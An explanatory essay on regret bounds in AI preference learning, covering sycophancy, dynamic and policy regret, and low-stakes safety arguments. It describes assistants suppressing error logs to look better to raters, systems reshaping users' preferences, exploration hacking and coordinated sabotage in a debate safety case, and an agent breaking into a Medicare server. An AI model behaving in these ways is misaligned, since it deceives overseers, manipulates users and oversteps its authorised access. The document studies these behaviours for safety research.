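To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So optimizing these rewards should help on most such prompts, but it still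 does harm on a large minority.

Some sycophancy has other causes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo-3-7B on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it in 11 ways that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

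Human raters did not choose the responses in this training data. For about half the pairs, the developers simply labeled a large model's response as better than a small model's. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo picked up this tendency even though the researchers found no example of sycophantic agreement in the data. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. If people would reject such answers in a direct comparison, the resulting loss is preference regret, which new comparisons could correct.

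*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. They mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Models began giving in to such objections after developers trained them to imitate good answers, before any preference training. Preference training then strengthened this tendency in one family of models and weakened it in another. Better raters would therefore not remove all of this behavior.

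### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who dislike flattery can still reward the wrong behavior if they cannot see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the expected outcomes under that belief. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with expected outcomes in place of actual ones. If the same events always look the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds the policy whose behavior looks best to the rater.

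In one of their examples, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2, a failure with an error message is worth −1, and a failure without one is worth −1.2 because it is harder to fix. If the log does not mention the installation, either it failed and the assistant suppressed the error, or the assistant skipped it, which is worth 0. A user who thinks such a log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure values it at −0.12.

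| Policy | Average value as it looks to the user | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Install and suppress errors | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Skip the installation | −0.12 | 0 |

The learner suppresses errors, which gives it zero preference regret but a true loss of 0.1 per task. Reporting errors would look better to the user only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

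Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the truly best one, and the rater overestimates it by more. A rater who is too suspicious can cause overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to show that it did the work, for instance by filling the log with details the user does not want. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults if it is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best.

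Developers could try to correct for what the rater does not see. If they knew exactly what the rater would believe after each observation, they could sometimes work out the true objective from the rater's choices, up to an additive constant. This is possible only if every change to the objective, other than adding a constant, would alter some of those choices.

The installation example fails this condition because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose a user who sees a success thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed errors. Raising the value of a success with suppression by 9 and lowering the value of a success without it by 1 leaves the user's expected value for a success unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The user's choices are therefore consistent with an objective that strongly rewards suppressing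 errors.

In the example with the overlong log, the condition holds and the choices reveal the true objective. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in such cases, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered objective. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. In practice, beliefs differ from person to person, and developers would have to estimate them.

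### Which part of the loss each remedy reduces

Better-informed raters reduce the part of rater error that comes from missing information. If the user in the installation example saw every error message, they would rate reporting those messages highest, and the rater error would disappear. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labor-intensive judgments based on full information with many easier ones, or letting raters question the model about what it did.

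Giving raters more time may not be enough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one of the question-answering rewards came from people who had judged answers without a time limit. Training on that reward still led evaluators to approve many more wrong answers, although these evaluators did have a time limit. Information also doesn't help much if users recognize flattery and choose it anyway. Independent raters might do better, since Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement with their own mistakes when they rate answers to their own questions.

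Delayed feedback reduces rater error when the harm becomes clear later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with one pattern Sharma and colleagues observed, in which users sent personal messages Claude had written and then regretted it. But most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported expressed no regret, so their later ratings might be just as wrong. Delay can also increase preference regret by reducing the amount of data. If only one user in 100 answers a follow-up question, the learner's estimates are about 10 times less precise after the same number of conversations.

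AI-assisted judging can reduce rater error by finding faults that people miss. One model can check the work, or two models can debate it in front of a judge. However, the AI's own mistakes then become part of the rater error. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred responses with more potential to disempower users.

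Developers can also use AI judges in a more targeted way, to penalize agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common. In the example where the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for agreement and returns the trained model to 20%. To apply the penalty, developers need a judge that recognizes even implied agreement, and they have to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

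## When preferences change, or are changed by the system

Few users want the same things over a million rounds. They may tire of an assistant's style, or news may change the answer they want to a familiar question. Regret against a single fixed arm then means little. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a two-arm example in which everyone prefers A to B during the first half of the run and B to A during the second. A learner that always shows A gives everyone the answer they would reject throughout the second half, but it has zero regret against either arm because B's losses in the first half cancel its wins in the second.

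Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best arm in each round. In the example, A falls short by 0.5 in each of the last 500,000 rounds of a million-round run, so the dynamic regret is 250,000. No learner can keep dynamic regret low however preferences change. If a coin toss before each round decided which of the two arms everyone would prefer, any learner would show the wrong arm half the time and lose 0.25 per round on average. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much preferences change.

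### The price of following change

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove a regret bound on the order of √(KLT), where L is the number of periods during which preferences stay fixed. A learner would get the same formula by treating each period as a separate problem. If the periods are equally long, each lasts T/L rounds and adds regret of about √(KT/L), so L of them add up to √(KLT). With 10 arms, a million rounds and L = 10, this comes to 10,000, compared with about 3,200 for fixed preferences.

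Their algorithm must be given L in advance to achieve this rate. Otherwise the bound is L√(KT), or about 31,600 here. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than √(KLT) in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore tends to zero only if changes become rarer as the run gets longer. If preferences change every 1,000 rounds, the bound for 10 arms stays at 0.1 per round however long the run is.

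For gradual change, Saha and Gupta use the total variation V, the sum over rounds of the largest change in any pairwise probability from one round to the next. A probability that drifts from 0.4 to 0.6 contributes 0.2, however long it takes. The regret bound is then on the order of V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 21,500 for 10 arms, a million rounds and V = 1.

A learner that restarts every τ rounds shows where this rate comes from. Learning adds about √(Kτ) regret per block, or T√(K/τ) in total, and drift within the blocks adds up to about Vτ. The best block length balances these two terms, since short blocks waste data and long ones use outdated data. Within a block, drifting preferences can be treated as fixed preferences described by a slightly wrong model. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) makes this connection precise for learners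 that observe rewards directly.

To follow changing preferences, an algorithm must also keep showing people arms they have already rejected, because one of them may have become the best. Saha and Gupta also use two competing bandit algorithms, each of which chooses every arm with at least some minimum probability. In the example's settings for L = 10, that minimum is 0.2%, so people see each arm at least 4,000 times on average over the million rounds. If an arm is a dangerous answer, people see it at least that often too, even if everyone has always rejected it.

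Kleine Buening and Saha gave the first algorithm that does not need the number of changes as an input. Its bound is on the order of K√(LT), where L counts only changes of the Condorcet winner, so two poor arms can swap places every round without affecting the bound. The algorithm brings rejected arms back at random times and starts over once it has ruled out every arm. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, improved the dependence on K under stronger assumptions. They also compared several algorithms in a simulation with 10 arms and 50,000 rounds, in which each change reshuffled the ranking of the arms. The table shows average dynamic regret over 50 runs.

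| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | 140 | 14,142 |
| Suk and Agarwal's algorithm | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Interleaved Filter never detects that people's preferences have changed, because it has stopped testing other arms by then. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm does detect the change, but its regret is about 22 times as high as Interleaved Filter's when preferences stay the same.

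### Changes that no learner can follow

Even if the best arm changes every round, the changes hardly matter when another arm is always a close second, because the learner can keep showing that arm. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only significant shifts, a notion that Kleine Buening and Saha adapted from ordinary bandits. An arm has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if its gaps to the best arm of each round add up to at least √(Kn), roughly what a learner would lose anyway while learning fixed preferences. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret over some stretch since the last such shift, so until then the learner could keep showing at least one arm without significant regret.

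Ideally, regret would grow as √(KT) when there are no significant shifts. For three arms and a million rounds, that is about 1,700. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can guarantee this, or any sublinear rate, if the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner. In their construction, a fair coin decides before each round which of two mirrored sets of preferences applies:

| Probability that | First set | Second set | Average |
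|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| B beats C | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| A beats C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A is the best arm under the first set and C under the second. B always trails the best arm by 0.0005, so a learner that showed only B would have a dynamic regret of 500 over a million rounds. B doesn't have significant regret over any stretch of the run, so no significant shift occurs. But the learner doesn't know which set applies, and every duel it observes is a fair coin flip, whichever arms it picks, so it can't use the data to distinguish B from A or C.

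The proof turns this into a bound by counting appearances. With two arms per round, a million rounds have two million places. Each time A or C appears, it is the worst arm with probability one half, so its average gap is at least 0.25. A round's regret is the average of its two arms' gaps, so each appearance adds at least 0.125 on average. If A and C together fill at least half of the places, the regret is at least 125,000, or T/8.

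Otherwise B fills more than half. If B and C swap roles, so that C is the safe arm, the learner sees the same coin flips and shows B just as often, but B's appearances now add more than 125,000 to the regret. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least T/8 in one of the two problems.

The result does not contradict the earlier bounds, because the preferences change in about half of all rounds. Over a million rounds, L is therefore about 500,000, and √(KLT) exceeds the largest possible regret.

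The construction could describe users who disagree. Suppose A and C take opposite sides in a dispute, B is neutral, and half of the users are on each side. Users always choose their own side's answer over the other side's, but barely distinguish either from B. B would suit everyone almost perfectly, yet no number of comparisons would reveal this. A learner that could observe which side each user was on would not have this problem.

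These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but violate the stochastic triangle inequality, because the gap between A and C is 0.5 while the two smaller gaps sum to 0.001. Suk and Agarwal also describe a case that satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong transitivity. One arm always has slightly less than an even chance of beating each of the other two, and which of those two is certain to beat the other changes at random. The first arm is safe, but its duels are so close to coin flips that the learner cannot tell it is safe.

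When both conditions hold in every round, any arms b and c satisfy

gap between best and c ≤ 2 × (gap between best and b) + (gap between b and c).

If b is safe, the first term on the right stays small. An arm c with high regret must then lose to b by a noticeable margin on average, so comparisons can reveal it. The inequality fails in the construction because C can trail the best arm by 0.5 while trailing B by only 0.0005. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of √(KLT) up to logarithmic factors, where L counts only significant shifts, and it does not need to know how many there are. The guarantee therefore applies if each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, even though users disagree.

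Bounds on Borda regret need neither condition. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, prove a bound on the order of L^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L counts significant shifts in Borda scores. This bound does not help the learner in the construction, because B's Borda score is 0.5 in every round and the winner's is 0.75, so B is not safe by this standard and significant shifts are frequent.

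### Adversarial and corrupted feedback

The √(KT) bound on regret against the best fixed arm holds even if an adversary chooses new preferences every round. Saha and Gupta prove a version that holds with high probability, and the same guarantee applies to regret against the von Neumann winner of the preferences averaged over the run. In the construction above, these averaged preferences are all 0.5, so every arm is equally good by this measure, including A, which half of the users reject whenever they see it next to C.

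Corruption is a milder case, in which preferences stay fixed but an adversary alters the results of some duels, as when a company pays people to vote for answers that mention its product. Saha and Gaillard let C be the number of altered results among all the duels with the best arm that could have taken place. Their algorithm's regret bound rises by 2C. If C is 1,000, the bound for 10 arms with gaps of 0.05 goes from about 12,200 to 14,200. An earlier bound contained the term K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. That term would be two million here. But if the adversary corrupts a constant share of rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and average regret need not tend to zero.

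### Change of mind or noise

Whether a learner should follow a change depends on why people's answers differ. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

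This could happen without anyone's preferences changing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose fixed rewards for two patients differ by 1.4 picks the less preferred patient about 20% of the time. But models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions also agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, which suggests that some people changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and these errors grew over time.

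Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change in preference that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. A learner may not be able to tell the two apart from choices alone. If it has low dynamic regret, it adapts to both, so if raters get tired and start to favor short answers, it will learn to write short answers. The study used simple predictive models and a single moral question, so the rates may differ for people who rate chat responses.

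*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists preference drift as a significant challenge for training language models with DPO. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) offers one remedy, which weights a comparison from period t by γ^(T−1−t), where T − 1 is the latest period and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a comparison from 10 periods ago counts 35% as much as a new one. The model adapts to new preferences, but its estimates stay about as noisy as if it had only 19 periods of data, however long developers collect comparisons. If the apparent changes in preferences are only noise, this weighting discards useful data.

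### When users react to the system

The preference changes discussed so far have causes outside the learner's control. An assistant can also change preferences, for example by persuading users or getting them used to flattery. Neither fixed-arm regret nor dynamic regret accounts for this influence. Both measure how much better another arm would have done with the same users in the same states of mind, even though what the learner showed earlier may have produced those states.

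*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme case. One particular first action gives the learner a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does then, and any other first action gives it a loss of 0. An assistant might be in this position if a bad first answer made a user distrust everything it said afterwards. The learner has zero ordinary regret in either case, because once the user has lost trust, no other answer would have done better.

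Policy regret corrects the comparison. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by playing the best single arm from the start, with users reacting to that arm instead. If the learner in the example has a 50% chance of choosing the bad first action, its expected policy regret over a million rounds is about 500,000. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

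The example also proves that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if users may react to the learner's whole history. Arora and colleagues give a guarantee for users who react only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for τ rounds and treats the average result as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a batch still depend on the previous action, which gives

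policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R is the bound on ordinary regret. With K arms, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). For 10 arms, a million rounds and R(T) = √(KT), the best batch length gives a bound of about 88,000 when m is 10 and 415,000 when m is 1,000. People who change their political views because of an assistant are unlikely to forget its answers after 1,000 rounds, and some effects may be irreversible.

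Even where a bound is possible, policy regret relies on users' own ratings, including those of users the system has changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates this at −100. After he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100, and he remains one as long as the assistant keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Suppose he rates the assistant doing nothing at 0 in either state.

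| Behavior over a million rounds | Regret against a fixed action | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 0 | About 100 million |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary regret does not distinguish the two behaviors, since each is best according to the preferences Bob ends up with. Policy regret accounts for the influence, but it is lower when the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he then gives higher ratings.

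### Whose preferences should count

Avoiding this result requires deciding which version of Bob should judge the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. They define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

| Option | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
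| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Often permits little beyond inaction |
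| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version's, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's that the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning resemble the real-time option. Standard RLHF resembles the final or the myopic option, because raters judge a response after they have read it. A rater can therefore prefer a response because it persuaded them, which is one way to understand sycophancy.

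Judging a system by a person's initial preferences means it gains nothing by changing them, but this can still lead to harmful influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy by this standard keeps him one, and pushes him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he asks for more of the same. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every step at −10.

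A system that looks only one step ahead has less incentive to influence users' preferences. Influencing Bob increases total reward only if the interaction lasts more than two steps, and a typical bandit algorithm chooses each response for its immediate reward. But clickbait brings immediate reward and reduces users' trust later, so a system that ignores later steps will choose it. Planning further ahead may prevent this. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive for harmful influence.

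The most cautious option requires that every version of the person rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction. This allows influence that every version would welcome, as they might a good tutor's. But for Bob, only inaction meets this requirement, because the conspiracy theorist and the man he was before disagree about every other policy. Real people may disagree less with their future selves than the people in these simple examples do, which would give a system more room to help them.

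Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can result from influence that most people would approve of. If the assistant gave Bob piano exercises that he hated at first and later loved, every preference, and therefore every regret, would be the same as with the conspiracy theories. Developers cannot distinguish the two cases using ratings alone, so they have to judge what kind of influence is acceptable before they choose which regret to minimize.

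## What an average over rounds allows a single error to cost

Even if regret measures exactly the harm people want to avoid, a regret bound limits only the total. If the loss in each round is at most 1, a √T bound allows a total loss of 1,000 over a million rounds. The learner could lose 0.001 in every round, or nothing in 999,000 rounds and the full 1 in each of the other 1,000.

The pattern of losses hardly matters if a loss of 1 is a dull answer. But suppose that most mistakes by the assistant managing a company's servers have a loss of 1, while deleting the only copy of the customer database has a loss of 100,000. Regret bounds apply only when losses stay within a known range, usually 0 to 1, so we have to divide every loss by 100,000 before using one. The bound of 1,000 then equals 100 million in the original units. An assistant that made an ordinary mistake in every round would lose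 1 million, or 1% of that. The bound therefore no longer limits ordinary mistakes at all, and it also allows up to 1,000 deletions.

Over a longer run, the bound allows a lower average loss but more deletions. At 100 million rounds, the allowed loss per round falls from 100 of the old units to 10, while the number of allowed deletions rises from 1,000 to 10,000. To rule out deletions entirely, the bound on the total loss would have to stay below 1 in the new units, and a bound that grows with T will exceed that in a long run. Some theorists therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses, so that one certain catastrophe makes the product zero.

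### The cap on preference regret

Regret in a dueling bandit depends only on win probabilities, so the figure of 100,000 does not affect it, and no arm's regret can exceed 0.5. Suppose someone asks about the dose of a drug, and one answer is in the wrong language while another gives a fatal dose. If everyone would reject both answers, both have a regret of 0.5.

Each time the fatal answer appears next to the best one, it adds 0.25 to the usual average-gap regret, so a bound of 1,000 allows it to appear 4,000 times. A slightly clumsy answer that loses to the best one by 51% to 49% adds 0.005 when paired with it, so 50 such appearances add as much regret as one appearance of the fatal answer. A learner could replace 51 slightly clumsy answers with the best answer, give one fatal answer it would not otherwise have given, and end up with lower regret.

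The proofs depend on this cap. Runs in which Interleaved Filter settles on the wrong arm add only a small constant to its expected regret because no round has a regret above 1, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out. If the regret in a round could reach 100,000, the constant would be 100,000.

Regret measured in Bradley–Terry rewards has no fixed cap, but people's choices limit it. The reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the better one. If raters click the wrong button once in 1,000 comparisons, those odds cannot exceed 999 to 1, so the gap cannot exceed 6.9. The fatal dose then adds about as much regret as seven answers that people reject 73% of the time. To give it more weight, developers need information other than choices, such as a separate rating of how much harm an answer could do.

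### Why low regret requires some bad choices

A learner cannot avoid bad arms from the start, because it does not yet know which arms are bad. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 how often it has to try them. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, state the theorem for consistent algorithms. An algorithm is consistent if, in every problem of a given class, the expected number of times it plays each inferior arm grows more slowly than any power of T, even T^0.01. For large T, any such algorithm satisfies, to leading order,

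expected plays of arm i ≥ log T / d(μᵢ, μ*),

where μᵢ is the mean reward of arm i, μ* is that of the best arm, and d is the KL divergence between their reward distributions. If the inferior arm succeeds 10% of the time and the best arm 90%, d is about 1.76, and a run of a million rounds needs about 8 plays of the inferior arm.

As in Yue and colleagues' lower bound for duels, the reason is that the learner might be facing a slightly different problem in which arm i is the best. After n plays of arm i, the rewards it has seen are typically about e^(−nd) times as likely in that problem as in the actual one. If the learner gives up on the arm after half the required number of plays, this ratio is 1/√T, so in the other problem it would give up on the best arm with a probability of about 1/√T. It would then play inferior arms in nearly all of the T rounds, so the expected number of such plays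 is about √T, which means the algorithm is not consistent.

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, prove the corresponding result for duels. If an arm beats some better arm with probability p, the learner needs about log T / d(p) duels between the two to rule it out, where

d(p) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)).

The table assumes that the learner compares each inferior arm with the best one over a million rounds.

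| Chance of beating the best arm | d(p) | Duels needed | Regret from these duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.005 | 2,760 | 69 |
| 30% | 0.082 | 168 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.637 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0% | 0.693 | 20 | 5.0 |

In a run of a million rounds, a learner has to show even a response that everyone always rejects about 20 times. A response as good as its opponent would still lose 20 duels in a row about once in a million attempts, and the learner cannot ignore that possibility over so many rounds. The figure of 20 comes from the leading term of a result about very long runs, so the exact minimum at a million rounds may differ. It is also an average, and Fan and Glynn show that algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins limit can do far worse in single runs.

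The response with a 1% chance of winning adds only about 5 to the regret, less than a tenth of what the nearly equal arm in the first row adds. But if each appearance causes 100,000 units of real harm, 22 appearances cause 2.2 million. A thousand such responses would need at least 20,000 appearances in total. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the same limit holds even if the learner knows that the arms form a consistent ranking.

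The RMED algorithm reaches this limit and never stops testing rejected arms. For each arm, it adds up d(p) for every duel against opponents that have beaten the arm at least half the time, with p estimated from the results so far. This total measures the evidence that the arm is not the best. In round t, RMED schedules the arm for another duel if its total exceeds the lowest total by no more than log t plus an allowance for the number of arms. Because log t keeps rising, every arm is eventually scheduled again. Between round one million and round one billion, the response with a 1% chance of winning would be shown to people about 11 more times.

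An algorithm can avoid these appearances only by giving up the guarantee for some problems. Fan and Glynn explain that the consistency condition excludes unnatural algorithms, which do very well on some problems and very badly on others. An assistant that never deletes a database, whatever its users seem to prefer, is inconsistent in this sense, because it would do badly if deleting the database were the best action. Most developers would accept that, and they can remove an action from the list of arms if they know in advance that it is disastrous. Learning from features also reduces the number of appearances, but somebody still has to see the first dangerous response of each kind.

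### Christiano's low-stakes argument

One defense of average-case guarantees accepts that a learner will make errors and assumes that no small number of them can do much damage. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed it in 2021, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, later built on it. The argument uses two quantities:

- ρ: the largest loss that any single decision can cause.
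- k: the retraining delay, meaning the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one.

Christiano measures the loss from a decision by assuming that the system acts as an aligned system would from then on. The loss therefore includes all later effects of the decision, such as customers leaving a year after a company loses their data. Preference regret is capped, and ordinary regret leaves out effects on later rounds, but Christiano's measure, ρ, has neither limitation.

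The goal is a total utility over T decisions within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's. Ignoring constants, if ρ = 1 and k = 100, the allowed loss is 100,000 over a million decisions, an average of 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is 1 million, an average of 0.01 per decision. The system can lose at most ρT, so the bound is informative only when T is larger than k², which is 10,000 decisions here.

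The argument starts from a perfect objective, one that scores every decision by its true value. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it eventually adapts because developers keep scoring the decisions it actually makes and retraining it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps and has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck). If no single decision does much harm, the total harm during adaptation is also small. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case before release and can concentrate on finding a good objective.

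Christiano concedes that a neural network's loss is not convex, so the √T bound does not strictly apply. He expects training to behave as if a similar bound held, as long as gradient descent can easily find an aligned model, and he says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the true value of each decision, partly because some consequences appear only years later. The system can at best match an aligned one as judged by what people can reasonably expect at the time.

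Christiano's largest concession is that the low-stakes assumption may be false. It requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources away from people, and he treats preventing such catastrophes as a separate problem. If ρ is 100,000 instead of 1, the average allowed loss falls to 0.1 only after 10 quadrillion decisions, by which point the bound allows 10 billion losses of the largest size.

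The condition on ρ also has to hold in every situation the system can reach. Suppose the company keeps 100 copies of its database on 100 servers. Deleting one copy does almost no harm while the other 99 exist. But if the same model manages all the servers and mistakes the copies for old files, it may delete them all, and the hundredth deletion does as much harm as deleting an only copy. Backups protect well against independent errors, but instances of the same model tend to make the same errors.

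A low-stakes setting does not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still cause great harm there if people did not understand what the steps were leading to. Retraining would not prevent this, because it corrects only what the objective measures as a loss.

### A safety case based on debate

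A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue over a question, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and the result determines their rewards. The hope is that honest answers win even when the subject is too difficult for people to judge unaided. The case rests on four claims:

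1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher level, ε, during deployment.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on online training. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes during deployment, and the developers retrain it every k steps with the same reward as before. This is Christiano's argument with an imperfect objective, and Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The first term is the loss from adapting, and the second is the loss from errors that remain even after successful training. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the second term is only 1% of the first at a million decisions. The two are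 equal at 10 billion decisions, and after that the second is larger. The bound on the average loss never falls below 0.001 per decision.

The first claim requires evidence that the model does not hold back during training. A bandit algorithm tries inferior arms because it is programmed to, but a language model produces its own training data. It might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies, such as a strong counterargument it is concealing, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for this. In one, developers freeze one debater and train its opponent further to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably was not holding back. In another, they generate many answers with a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the new model should be able to find. Buhl and colleagues do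 not yet know how to obtain a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

To support the fourth claim, the sketch severely limits what the agent can do. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacenter with no outside connection, and then sends out a research paper. The developers reset the datacenter after each run and use the paper only if it passes several further debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and argue that sabotage would still require some number Z of bad actions within one run.

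The average error rate alone does not show that Z bad actions in one run are unlikely. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.001, and Z is 5. A run then contains one bad action on average. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But a system that made all its errors in groups of five could sabotage 20% of runs with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues are concerned with this kind of coordination, so the developers would need a limit on errors within each run as well as on the average.

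The third and fourth claims fail when the stakes are high. The third fails because retraining comes too late, which leaves open the possibility that the model behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. The fourth fails by definition, because a few errors are then enough to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will not be low-stakes. They suggest running the debate on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which could reduce errors but would not fully restore the fourth claim. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

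### Whether present systems are low-stakes

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public website, read internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted data.

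The actual damage fits the low-stakes view, but one mild outcome is little evidence about ρ, the largest loss a decision could cause. Australia's deputy prime minister, quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), called the effects relatively minor because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. But the agent could run commands on a government server without permission, and the harm depended largely on what the server held and which commands the agent chose. The case wasn't isolated, since Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that models reached four Australian agencies in June.

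OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, 29 days later. Retraining corrects an error only if the score reflects it, so the delay, k, includes the time it takes someone to notice the error. If a million runs pass before anyone does, k is a million, and Christiano's bound gives no guarantee until the system has completed a trillion runs.

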